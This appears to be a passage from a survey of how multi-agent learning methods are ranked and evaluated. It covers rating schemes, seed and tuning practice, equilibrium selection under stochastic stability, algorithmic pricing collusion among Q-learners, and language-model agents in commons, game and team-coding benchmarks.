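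That removes the effect of duplicated tasks. However, a user who mostly needs team tasks done would want A, and Nash averaging gives them no way to enter that preference. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that the method, which they call "a harsh master", takes control away from the user.

"Re-evaluating Evaluation" applied Nash averaging to published scores for 20 agents, one of them a human player, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place. The paper's explanation is that the suite contained too many games that suited the learning methods of the time, so a plain average made those methods look better than people.

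Lanctot and colleagues found the result less stable than this suggests. On scores for eight agents, Nash averaging gave weight to only four of the 54 games. When they added a human and a random player, it gave weight to a different set of four, with only Breakout in common. Nash averaging also doesn't solve the problem of scale. On raw scores, it would have put all its weight on the skiing game, only because that game's rewards run below −10,000.

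Ratings can also jump after a small change in one method's advantage. Balduzzi and colleagues build a cycle of three methods and gradually give one an advantage. All three stay tied at 0 until the advantage reaches a threshold. Just past it, the favoured method gets all the weight, and the rating of one of the others drops from 0 to −1.5.

### α-Rank

With more than two players, or with payoffs that aren't opposed, a game can have many Nash equilibria, and they can be very hard to compute. α-Rank uses the long-run behaviour of an evolutionary process instead of an equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues emphasise that its solution is unique and efficient to compute in such games, which makes it more suitable for mixed-motive domains.

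At each step of the process, a player considers switching to another strategy and tends to switch if that would earn more. The parameter α sets how strongly the switches favour better payoffs. Switches to worse strategies keep a small probability, so the process can get from any strategy to any other, and the share of time it spends on each one settles to a fixed value in the long run. The strategies are ranked by these shares.

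In the rock-paper-scissors example, suppose the process picks one of the other methods at random and switches to it if it beats the current one. With three methods, the process spends a third of its time on each. If a second copy of scissors is added, two methods beat paper, so the process leaves paper twice as fast as it leaves any other method. It then spends 40% of its time on rock and 20% on each of paper and the two copies of scissors. Copies can therefore change this ranking, much as they change a plain average.

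α-Rank also assumes that the switching process is a good model of success. When α is very large, a switch that gains a hundredth of a point is as attractive as one that gains a hundred points. Lanctot and colleagues note that the scores again need normalising if a researcher uses α-Rank on a game between methods and tasks, as some have proposed.

### Rankings by vote

Lanctot and colleagues suggest treating each task as a voter. Each task's scores determine a ranking of the methods, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The rule uses only the rankings, so scores from different tasks don't have to be on the same scale.

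The ranking then depends on which voting rule is chosen. The paper's example is an imaginary pentathlon with three competitors. C beats A in three of the five events and B in three, while A beats B in four. C wins under a rule that selects the competitor who beats each rival in a majority of events. Under Borda count, which gives a competitor one point for each rival it beats in each event, A and C tie at six points.

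Even with Borda count, a third method can still reverse the order of the other two. In the scaling example above, when C scores 0 in the first domain and 52 in the second, the domains rank the methods A, B, C and B, C, A, so B beats A by three points to two. When C scores 9 and 0 instead, the rankings are A, C, B and B, A, C, and A beats B by three points to two.

Lanctot and colleagues prefer a rule called maximal lotteries. It works like this:

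1. For each pair of methods, count the tasks on which one beats the other, minus the tasks on which it loses.
2. Treat these margins as the payoffs of a two-player zero-sum game in which each player picks a method.
3. The equilibrium mixture is the winner. It may be a single method or several with different probabilities.
4. To get a full ranking, remove the winners and repeat with the rest.

In the scaling example, A and B win one domain each, and this rule ties them whichever set of scores C has. Adding a copy of scissors makes no difference either. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that Nash averaging is in effect a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, an idea from the 1960s, extended from vote margins to any two-player zero-sum payoffs.

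No scoring rule that always names a single winner can guarantee both that a method wins if it beats every other method head-to-head, and that a method that wins on two separate sets of tasks also wins when the sets are combined. Maximal lotteries guarantee both by allowing the result to be a set of probabilities over the methods.

They don't settle which tasks belong in the suite, however. Three team tasks outvote one dilemma by three to one, and three dilemmas outvote one team task. Lanctot and colleagues accept this deliberately, because a rule that ignored repeated tasks would also prevent users from giving extra weight to the tasks they care about. Here is how the main options respond to the changes described so far:

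| Scoring | Copy a method | Copy a task | Rescale one task's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average after min-max scaling | Can change in matches between methods | Can change | No change |
| Nash averaging | No change | No change | Can change |
| Maximal lotteries | No change | Can change | No change |

Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly concerned the limits of these guarantees. *Deviation Ratings* proposes a general rating that ignores copies, which earlier extensions of Nash averaging to more players and non-opposed payoffs didn't guarantee. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) notes that Nash averaging is invariant only to exact copies, whereas real suites and entry lists are full of near-copies. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses maximal lotteries for the same protection, and notes that the guarantees for smoothed versions of the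 equilibrium depend on which smoothing term is used.

The guarantees also depend on complete data. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) studies evaluators that choose which agents and tasks to sample as they go. Adding eight near-copies to a pool of eight agents generally raised the error in ranking the original eight, probably because the same number of samples had to cover twice as many agents.

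### What one ranking leaves out

A ranking can't represent a cycle, such as the one Balduzzi and colleagues examined among three Go programs: a version of AlphaGo with a value network, a version with a policy network, and an older program called Zen. The value version beat the policy version 70% of the time, the policy version always beat Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo gave the policy version a 59% chance of beating the value version, and the value version a 58% chance of beating Zen, so it favoured the wrong program in both matchups. Giving each program two extra numbers to describe its place in the cycle corrected both predictions.

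Voting also discards the size of each difference, as Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge. A method that narrowly wins two tasks and fails completely on the third beats its rival by two votes to one, even though the complete failure may be the only result that matters for a team of robots.

Any single number doesn't show what a method is good at. The two original scores show that A is the better choice for team tasks and B for dilemmas, but neither overall ranking does. Tešić and colleagues found that a high total in the Melting Pot contest didn't imply a high estimate for each social ability. In a mixed-motive domain, a ranking by own reward also leaves out what happened to the other agents.

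One way to choose between ranking rules is to see which best predicts new results. Lanctot and colleagues did this with 31,049 games of Diplomacy between people. They ranked the players using most of the games, then predicted the finishing order in 3,000 others. Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals a player beats head to head, had the lowest error and was significantly better than Elo. Borda count was significantly worse than Elo. This test suits games with a finishing order, but it doesn't show how much weight a designer should give a dilemma relative to a team task.

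### Seeds, intervals and tuning

Rankings are only meaningful if the individual scores are reliable, and often they aren't. Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 conference papers on cooperative learners, accepted between 2016 and 2022. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many omitted how often the agents were tested during training, or over how many episodes. Around 40% of the papers from 2021 had no ablation, a test that removes parts of a new method to find out which ones help.

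Published results for the same method also disagreed. On one SMAC map, papers reported very different win rates for QMIX. Differences in game version and training length explained some of this, but gaps remained between papers whose reported details all matched. Copying a competing method's score from an earlier paper is therefore a poor substitute for rerunning the method.

Most papers train each method only a few times, with different random seeds, because each run is expensive. Even with more runs, the choice of average can decide the winner. Here are invented win rates for eight runs of two methods:

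| | Win rates (%) | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 95, 93, 92, 91, 90, 89, 30, 20 | 75 | 90.5 |
| **B** | 84, 83, 82, 81, 79, 78, 77, 76 | 80 | 80 |

The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the runs. Gorsane and colleagues recommend it, following earlier work on single agents, because a few extreme runs can dominate the ordinary mean. They also recommend reporting the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other. Here, A's probability of improvement is 75%.

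This advice needs care when several agents learn together. A's two bad runs may have reached a different equilibrium, as some pairs in the Stag Hunt settle on hare. If so, the interquartile mean discards the runs that a researcher studying equilibrium selection needs to see. Plotting all the runs would avoid the problem.

Gorsane and colleagues suggest calculating confidence intervals with a stratified bootstrap. For each task, the researcher draws a new set of runs, at random and with replacement, from the runs already made on that task. The researcher then recalculates the overall score, repeats the process thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Because every resample contains the same tasks, the interval reflects variation between runs but not the choice of tasks, and it can be narrow even when the maps were chosen selectively.

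In Zhang and colleagues' Clean Up results, the new method scores 100 with a standard error of 25.9 over five seeds, while MAPPO scores 86.2 with a standard error of 3.6. With that much variation, the 14-point lead is weak evidence that the new method is better.

Tuning is harder for readers to see. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's score varies across groups of settings with a standard deviation of 5 points. If researchers try 20 groups of settings for their own method and one for the rival, their best score will on average be about 9 points higher than the rival's. Seeds and intervals won't reveal this, since the chosen settings may really be better than the rival's. Readers need to know how many groups of settings were tried for each method, and Gorsane and colleagues ask authors to report how they tuned both rival and new methods.

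### SMAC and overfitting

Researchers across a field can also tune their methods to one benchmark. Gorsane and colleagues found that by 2021 the best reported win rates on most of 14 popular SMAC maps were at or near 100%. Maps with win rates that high can no longer separate good methods from better ones, and years of small adjustments may have fitted the methods to those maps.

A more basic flaw in SMAC is that each map starts the same units in the same places against the same script, so battles unfold in much the same way every time. Ellis and colleagues, who built the successor SMACv2, trained agents that saw little besides the number of the current time step, and these agents still won often on some maps by learning a fixed sequence of moves. A high win rate on such a map is therefore poor evidence that agents can coordinate in response to what they see, which is what SMAC was supposed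 to test.

SMACv2 randomises the unit types and starting positions for each battle, so a memorised sequence of actions no longer works and agents have to respond to what they observe. The enemy is still scripted. A comparison with nearly blind agents would take little effort in other domains too, and would show how much of a score requires observation.

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested whether success on SMAC and a football simulator carries over to other team tasks. They ran eleven methods on tasks without opponents, including foraging, the warehouse, Overcooked and several games where agents see only images. Many methods that had led on SMAC or football could do worse than standard ones. For three of the eleven, earlier results came only from SMAC.

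Papadopoulos and colleagues think this supports the suspicion of overfitting. They argue that SMAC and football reward skills such as surviving attacks or tackling, while tasks without opponents depend more on exploring together and acting at the same moment. That argument also supports a milder conclusion, that the methods may be good at what SMAC tests but face different demands elsewhere, like method A in the dilemmas. Testing the same methods on new battles of the same kind could separate the two explanations. A large drop in performance on those battles would suggest overfitting, while a drop only on foraging or cooking would suggest a difference in skills.

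Some of the change may also come from the training budget. In the task where agents spread out over landmarks, Papadopoulos and colleagues used more agents and fewer training steps than Papoudakis and colleagues, and shorter training favours methods that learn quickly. Papadopoulos and colleagues also report training times, which most comparisons omit, so readers can see when a better score took more computation.

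## Do outcomes settle if learning goes on for much longer?

Even a large training budget doesn't always show where learning ends. When researchers say that agents have settled on an outcome, they can mean any of the following:

- **The end of the run:** what the agents were doing when the researchers stopped.
- **A stable fixed point:** behaviour that the learning rule leaves unchanged, and returns to after a small disturbance.
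- **The long-run share of time:** the fraction of rounds the agents would spend in each kind of behaviour if the run never ended.

Early and long-run outcomes can differ. The harvest in Perolat and colleagues' experiments collapsed before it recovered, so a shorter run could have ended in collapse. Agents can also leave a stable fixed point, because most learners keep trying random actions, and occasionally enough of these coincide to cause a large disturbance.

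### Ten agents and rare errors

Suppose ten agents play the Stag Hunt with h = 3. In each round, every agent looks at the proportion of the group that hunted stag in the last round and plays the best reply, which is stag if the proportion was above three-quarters. With probability 0.01, an agent does the opposite by mistake.

If everyone hunts stag, two errors in the same round do no lasting harm. Eight stag hunters are 80% of the group, so stag is still the best reply. A third error leaves only 70%, and then everyone's best reply is hare. The chance of at least three errors in one round is

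$$\sum_{k=3}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.01^k\, 0.99^{10-k} \approx 0.000114$$

so the group hunts stag for about 9,000 rounds on average. To get back, at least eight of the ten must err in the same round, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ rounds on average. A computer that simulated a million rounds a second would need seven years.

Both all-stag and all-hare are stable fixed points. Which one a researcher reports, for a group that starts on stag, depends mostly on the length of the run:

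| Length of run | Chance that the group is still hunting stag |
|---|---|
| 1,000 rounds | 89% |
| 10,000 rounds | 32% |
| 100,000 rounds | 0.001% |

Cooperation would usually look stable over 1,000 rounds but would collapse within 100,000. But if the error rate were 0.001, cooperation would last about 8 million rounds on average, so even a run of 100,000 rounds would almost always end in cooperation.

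Run length can also change what a metric measures. Crandall examined experienced regret, which compares a learner's average payoff with the average payoff its best option gave when the learner used it. After 50,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against S, the aspiration-based learner, every method he tested had low experienced regret, but their payoffs differed widely. This is probably in part because a learner that mostly defects throughout a long match has little experience of anything better.

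### Stochastic stability

*Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Foster and Young, 1990) introduced stochastic stability for systems that random events keep disturbing. An outcome is stochastically stable if the share of time the system spends in it over the long run does not approach zero as the error rate does. The paper showed that this differs from being an attractor, a state that the system returns to after a small disturbance. In the ten-agent example, all-stag is an attractor, but only all-hare is stochastically stable.

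Two papers turned this idea into a way of choosing between equilibria. Mailath, Kandori and Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993) found that ongoing random changes greatly reduce the number of outcomes that can persist. Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) gave a general method for calculating which outcomes persist, and found that when mistakes are very rare, a group typically plays one equilibrium almost all the time.

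For a game with two equilibria, the calculation comes down to counting errors. Yildiz, in *Learning*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, derives the ratio of the time spent in each. If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, the ratio for the ten agents is roughly

$$\frac{\text{time on stag}}{\text{time on hare}} \approx \frac{\binom{10}{8}\,\varepsilon^{8}}{\binom{10}{3}\,\varepsilon^{3}} = \frac{3}{8}\,\varepsilon^{5}$$

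which is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ at an error rate of 0.01, and falls to zero as errors become rarer. With h = 1, the counts swap. The group needs eight errors to leave stag and three to leave hare, so all-stag is the stochastically stable outcome. In symmetric two-by-two games, this rule selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, which has the larger basin of attraction.

The long run may matter little in practice, because the wait grows rapidly with the number of agents. By the same calculation, with 30 agents instead of ten, it takes eight errors to upset all-stag, and the average wait is 2 billion rounds. With 50 agents, the average wait is about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds. Ellison (1993) argues in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that when anyone in a large population can meet anyone else, the population's behaviour over any realistic period depends largely on its history.

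Errors spread much faster if agents respond only to their neighbours. Suppose the 30 agents are in a circle, and each responds to what it and the agents on either side did in the last round. One hare hunter reduces the proportion of stag hunters to two-thirds for itself and both neighbours, so the neighbours switch to hare, then their neighbours do, and so on around the circle. An error occurs about once every four rounds, and hare then takes at most 15 more rounds to reach everyone. Stag therefore lasts about 20 rounds rather than 2 billion, even though the payoffs, error rate and number of agents are the same.

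### When errors depend on payoffs

These predictions assume that agents err equally often whatever they are earning. In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) object that if errors represent experiments, agents should experiment less when they are doing well. Suppose the ten agents err once in a hundred times when hunting hare but once in a million when hunting stag. The three errors needed to upset all-stag would then occur about once in 8 × 10¹⁵ rounds, while the group would still leave all-hare about once in 2 × 10¹⁴ rounds. It would therefore spend about 97% of its time hunting stag.

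Bergin and Lipman prove a more general result. If error rates can vary between states, they can be chosen so that the process comes arbitrarily close to any long-run pattern that is possible without errors, such as staying at either equilibrium forever. The error rates have to shrink at different speeds for this to work, since a constant ratio between them doesn't change which outcome is stochastically stable. A prediction of this kind therefore depends on a theory of why agents err.

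Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, build such a theory into the learning rule. Each player holds a belief about how the others play, and learning proceeds in long blocks of rounds called epochs:

1. During an epoch, every player plays a near-best reply to its belief.
2. At the end, each player may test its belief against the actions it saw.
3. If the belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random.
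4. If the belief passes, the player still draws a new one with probability $\xi^{f(u)}$, where $u$ is the payoff it expects, $f$ is an increasing function and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1.

A satisfied player therefore explores less. Yang and Wu prove that as $\xi$ approaches zero, players spend almost all their time at the approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest $f(u)$ among the players. If $f(u) = u$, these equilibria are the best ones for the worst-off player.

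The first example is the Stag Hunt with h = 3, where the rule selects stag. With $\xi = 0.1$, a player whose belief passes the test abandons that belief with probability 0.0001 when both hunt stag and 0.001 when both hunt hare. The size of the basins doesn't matter, because one player's new belief can upset an equilibrium. If that player then acts in a way that contradicts its partner's belief, the partner's test fails and both draw new beliefs.

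Players can also use exploration to their own advantage. In Battle of the Sexes, one player prefers the opera, where it gets 2 and its partner gets 1, and the other prefers football, where the payoffs are reversed. If both use $f(u) = u$, both outcomes are stochastically stable. If the football fan instead uses $f(u) = u - 0.1$, it explores slightly more often at every payoff. Only football is then stochastically stable, because the football fan is more likely to disrupt the opera outcome than its partner is to disrupt the football outcome.

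The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes. With $\xi = 0.1$ in the Stag Hunt, the tests must be wrong less than once in a hundred million times. By Yang and Wu's formula, detecting even a fairly large mismatch of 0.1 beyond the test's tolerance takes about 7,600 rounds per epoch. If both players test after every epoch, a pair hunting hare would wait about 500 epochs, or nearly 4 million rounds, before either tried a new belief. An experiment of a million rounds would usually end at whichever equilibrium the pair reached first.

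Attitudes to risk can also reverse the prediction. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) keeps the error rate the same everywhere but lets agents value uncertain payoffs above or below their average. The result implies that in the Stag Hunt with h = 3, a large population selects stag only if its members prefer a coin flip between 4 and 0 to a certain 3. If agents differ in their attitudes to risk, the population may not coordinate at all. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) gives conditions under which the only stochastically stable outcome is a polarized one, which lowers total welfare.

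### The Prisoner's Dilemma after Axelrod

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and described them in his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*. The first had 14 entries plus a random player, and the second had 62 entries. Tit-for-tat won both, though it can never outscore its partner in a match. It won by earning steady cooperation from many partners, while more aggressive strategies did badly against each other.

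Axelrod then ran an evolutionary version of the second tournament, in which strategies that scored well became more common in the next generation. One entry, Harrington, had come eighth by exploiting weaker strategies. It grew at first, but after about 200 generations the strategies it exploited were dying out, and by generation 1,000 it had nearly vanished too. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy at the end. M-Qubed later declined for a similar reason in Crandall and Goodrich's constant-sum games.

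That simulation only changed the proportions of existing strategies. If new strategies can appear, they can displace tit-for-tat. In a 1987 paper, *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that when future rounds matter enough, the right mix of new strategies can invade any population that plays a single deterministic strategy.

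Suppose two rare strategies enter a population of tit-for-tat players. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average payoffs per round over 100 rounds are:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against suspicious tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 | 2.5 |
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | 3 | 2.97 |

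When a suspicious player opens by defecting, tit-for-tat defects in return, and the two then take turns defecting for the rest of the match. Tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate after a single defection, so both players cooperate from then on. As long as a few suspicious players keep appearing, tit-for-two-tats earns more than tit-for-tat and spreads.

Errors cause a similar problem between two tit-for-tat players, because one accidental defection starts a long series of retaliations. When errors are rare but play goes on indefinitely, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes, and each player averages 2.25 points per round. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund let populations evolve under such conditions in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992). Tit-for-tat helped cooperation replace defection but then gave way to a more generous version that forgives about a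 third of defections.

Their 1993 paper allowed strategies to depend on both players' last moves, and a different strategy, called win-stay, lose-shift, usually won in the long run. It repeats its last action after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then both return to cooperation. The strategy is weak against permanent defectors because it cooperates with them every second round. The defectors then average 3 per round, the same as two win-stay, lose-shift players earn with each other.

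Some populations never stop changing. In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (2005), Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak studied a finite population with three strategies: always defect, always cooperate and tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat spreads among defectors. Unconditional cooperators then replace it, because the model slightly reduces tit-for-tat's payoff for keeping track of the partner. Defectors then exploit the cooperators, and the cycle starts again. The only strict equilibrium, where any change of strategy lowers a player's payoff, is permanent defection. Yet the population can spend nearly all its time at tit-for-tat, which is not an equilibrium in this model.

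Adding more strategies doesn't make outcomes settle. *In and out of equilibrium I*, a 2016 paper by Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen, proves that if players are patient enough, a population can leave any equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A new strategy that earns as much as the existing ones can spread by chance, and its presence then gives a second new strategy an advantage.

Unconditional cooperators can make a tit-for-tat population vulnerable to defectors. If tracking the partner doesn't reduce payoffs and nobody makes mistakes, they earn 3 per round like everyone else, so their share rises and falls by chance. Over 100 rounds, a permanent defector averages 1.04 per round against tit-for-tat and 5 against an unconditional cooperator. It earns more than 3 overall once unconditional cooperators make up about half the population. Selection doesn't limit their share before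 that point, so tit-for-tat can appear stable for a long time before it collapses.

### Learning that never settles

Some learners keep changing even without errors or newcomers. Suppose two gradient learners play Matching Pennies, where $x$ is the matcher's probability of heads and $y$ is the other player's. At each step, the matcher changes $x$ by $0.05(2y-1)$ and the other player changes $y$ by $-0.05(2x-1)$.

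At equilibrium, both learners play heads with probability one half. If they start anywhere else, they circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and their distance from it doubles about every 140 steps until one of them reaches a probability of 0 or 1. Over a full lap, each plays heads close to half the time on average, so a researcher who looks only at averages might think they had learned the equilibrium. Over a window of ten steps, the same learners could seem to play heads much more often than tails.

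Learning can also be chaotic, as Rudd-Jones and colleagues note. Chaotic behaviour moves irregularly within a limited region, and two runs that start almost identically end up far apart. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (2002), Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer found chaos when two players learn a version of rock-paper-scissors.

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2013), Tobias Galla and J. Doyne Farmer tested how common such behaviour is by giving two learners 50 actions each and filling the payoff tables with random numbers. When the players' interests were opposed and they forgot old payoffs slowly, learning was often chaotic. When they forgot quickly, it usually reached a single fixed point. When their interests were aligned and they forgot slowly, there were many fixed points, and which one they reached depended on where they started. In these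 random games, changing only how quickly the players forgot could determine whether learning settled.

Could a better learning rule always reach an equilibrium? Two theorems rule this out for large classes of rules:

| | Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) | Milionis and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| **Title** | *Uncoupled dynamics do not lead to Nash equilibrium* | *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* |
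| **What a player may use** | Everyone's current strategy and its own payoffs | Everyone's current strategy and everyone's payoffs |
| **Kind of rule** | Smooth, without chance, in continuous time | Continuous, without chance, in steps or continuous time |
| **Result** | No rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game | In some games, no rule converges to the Nash equilibria from every starting point |

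Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem covers only learners that don't use their opponents' payoffs, so it doesn't apply to LOLA, which uses the opponent's payoffs to predict the opponent's next step. Milionis and colleagues dropped that restriction and still found games in which no learning rule is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. Those games are unusual, because tiny changes to the payoffs would destroy the structure the proof relies on. Their second result, for approximate equilibria, covers a larger set of games, and a randomly filled payoff table has a nonzero chance of being one of them.

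Neither theorem implies that learning fails in any particular game. Gradient learners do reach an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt from nearly every starting point. Both theorems leave out rules that use chance and remember earlier rounds. In 2006, Hart and Mas-Colell described such a rule, which reaches a pure equilibrium in any game that has one. A player repeats its action if nobody changed actions between the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks at random. This amounts to a blind search through 10 billion combinations when ten players have ten actions each.

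Yang and Wu's method also uses randomness and a record of past play, so the theorems don't apply to it. It doesn't converge in the usual sense either, because players keep leaving the equilibrium and returning to it.

### How long do high prices last?

Research on pricing software shows how much run length and exploration can affect a practical conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues had two Q-learning sellers choose among 15 prices, with a memory of both prices from the previous round. The sellers learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other did the same, and both returned to high prices within a few rounds. The researchers interpreted this as a learned punishment for undercutting.

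The sellers chose prices at random with probability $e^{-\beta t}$ in round $t$, so they explored less over time. In the paper's main example, $\beta$ is 4 × 10⁻⁶, so 82% of choices are still random after 50,000 rounds and about 2% after a million. The researchers treated a run as finished when neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds. Prices settled in these runs partly because the sellers had nearly stopped experimenting.

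Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment and saw the same response to a price cut. They then switched learning off and tested the finished policies. High prices largely persisted, but the response to price cuts did not explain why. The policies discouraged only cuts that no profit-maximising seller would choose, and a well-chosen cut would have been profitable. Prices stayed high because neither seller tried such a cut.

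If that is right, these prices should be less likely to last when exploration continues. Carissimo and colleagues kept the exploration rate fixed, and their equilibrium prices stayed close to the competitive level. But their runs were far shorter and their market was different, so exploration may not fully explain the result. They also cite earlier studies in which collusion broke down when the algorithms met opponents they had not trained against, or when exploration favoured low prices.

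*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) examines the fraction of time that prices are high while learning and exploration continue, rather than the usual question of whether they are high when learning stops. This fraction is predicted by the stability of the equilibria, and it is closer to what customers would experience from software that never stops adjusting.

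But continued exploration doesn't always favour customers. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends the hypothesis-testing method to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. Less output means higher prices, and each firm sees a noisy signal of everyone's output. If the firms are patient, remember enough past signals and observe each other accurately enough, every stochastically stable outcome is collusive, and even the worst-off firm earns more than the competitive benchmark. Firms of equal size and cost can get arbitrarily close to monopoly profits.

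This happens because a firm explores less when it earns more. Competing firms are dissatisfied, so they keep experimenting and disrupt the competition, while colluding firms have little reason to experiment. Longer memory never lowers the profit measure that the process selects, because firms that remember ten rounds can still use any strategy available to firms that remember nine. Like other results about stochastic stability, the theorem applies in the limit as exploration becomes ever rarer, and it doesn't establish how long a real market would take to get there.

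A common objection to the Q-learning results is that learning takes too long. A million rounds would take almost two years if sellers changed prices once a minute, and more than 2,700 years if they changed them daily. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) discusses the argument by den Boer and colleagues that ordinary Q-learning is too slow to be a credible threat. Updating the estimates for all prices after every round, instead of only the estimate for the price charged, makes learning much faster, but prices then usually fall to the competitive level. The paper reports a way to learn faster without building economic knowledge into the algorithm, which would weaken the objection.

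Simpler software may raise prices above the competitive level without much time or any punishment. Many firms ignore their rivals, estimate demand from their own past prices and sales, and set the price that looks most profitable. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) proves that if such firms start by experimenting within a suitable range of similar prices, they all end up charging more than the competitive price. The result holds as both the experimenting period and the period after it grow very long, so a longer run would not undo the effect of the firms' starting prices.

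## What do tests with language-model agents add?

In grid worlds and matrix games, agents usually begin with no knowledge of the domain and learn from its rewards. An agent built on a large language model already has a great deal of knowledge from the model's training on human writing. It reads the rules and its goal as text and replies with a message or an action. Researchers can therefore build domains around promises, excuses and phone calls to a clinic, which are hard to represent in a grid world.

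These tests also measure something different. At step $t$, the agent chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid c_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $c_t$ for its context, the text it has in front of it at that moment. The context includes its instructions, recent messages and any notes it has saved. Reinforcement learning changes $\theta$. In most tests of language-model agents, $\theta$ stays fixed and only $c_t$ changes. The results then reflect dispositions that the model acquired elsewhere, plus whatever adapting it can do by reading.

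A language model with fixed weights is, like tit-for-tat, a fixed policy that responds to earlier rounds, though a much more complicated one. The word "learner" fits better when an agent keeps notes from one episode to the next and plays differently because of them. Researchers could check for this by erasing some agents' notes and comparing how the agents play afterwards. The word also applies when researchers train the weights on the domain's rewards, which none of the tests below did.

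Fixed weights also limit what researchers can vary. Researchers can start gradient learners in the Stag Hunt at any probability of hunting stag, but they can change a language model's starting probability only by changing the model or its prompt.

### Lakes, bargains and arcade games

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a commons dilemma played in natural language. In one version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100. If everyone takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake refills every month. If everyone takes 12, the stock falls to 80 and then to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month.

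The models tested all dated from 2024 or earlier, and even the best kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. This suggests that many overfished because they hadn't worked out the consequences, rather than out of greed.

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a contest similar to Melting Pot's. Entrants' agents met unfamiliar partners in scenarios that involved bargaining and collective action. The agents had particular trouble when they needed to persuade others or enforce a norm.

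*VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen models pictures of ten games, including Hanabi, Overcooked, poker, Pong and a version of the Coin Game. The models recognised most of what was on the screen, and OpenAI's o3 identified 85% of the elements correctly. But o3 correctly predicted other players' next moves only 46.6% of the time, against 23% for random guessing, and no other model did better. On a scale where random play scores 0 and near-optimal play scores 100, the best average return was 31.4.

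Some open-source models did about as well as the commercial reasoning models in the mixed-motive games by playing for mutual benefit. When a model plays a copy of itself, a friendly disposition can raise its score as much as skill can. The models in this test, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were several generations old by December 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what the newest models can do.

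### When does a team do better than one agent?

In *CooperBench*, two coding agents each add a feature to the same program, and the features can conflict. Across 600 tasks, success fell by 30% on average when agents worked together instead of alone. The CooperBench documentation, which describes a version with 652 tasks, reports that pairs succeeded 25% of the time with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about half as often as one agent that did both jobs. It attributes 42% of failures to wrong expectations about the partner, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication.

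*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Its test domain is an online role-playing game in which 3 to 20 agents have different skills and possessions. In one task, miners dig ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge the bars into weapons. Agents have 25 to 55 rounds and can coordinate only by chat. Gemini 3 Flash solved 52% of the 100 main tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all had much stronger models by December 2026.

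Shu and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Flash in other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Random actions, no model | 5.7% |
| Team that can't talk but has a plan written by people | 17.6% |
| Team that can't talk | 22.9% |
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6% |
| Team that can talk | 52.0% |
| Team in which one agent sees every message and coordinates | 60.0% |

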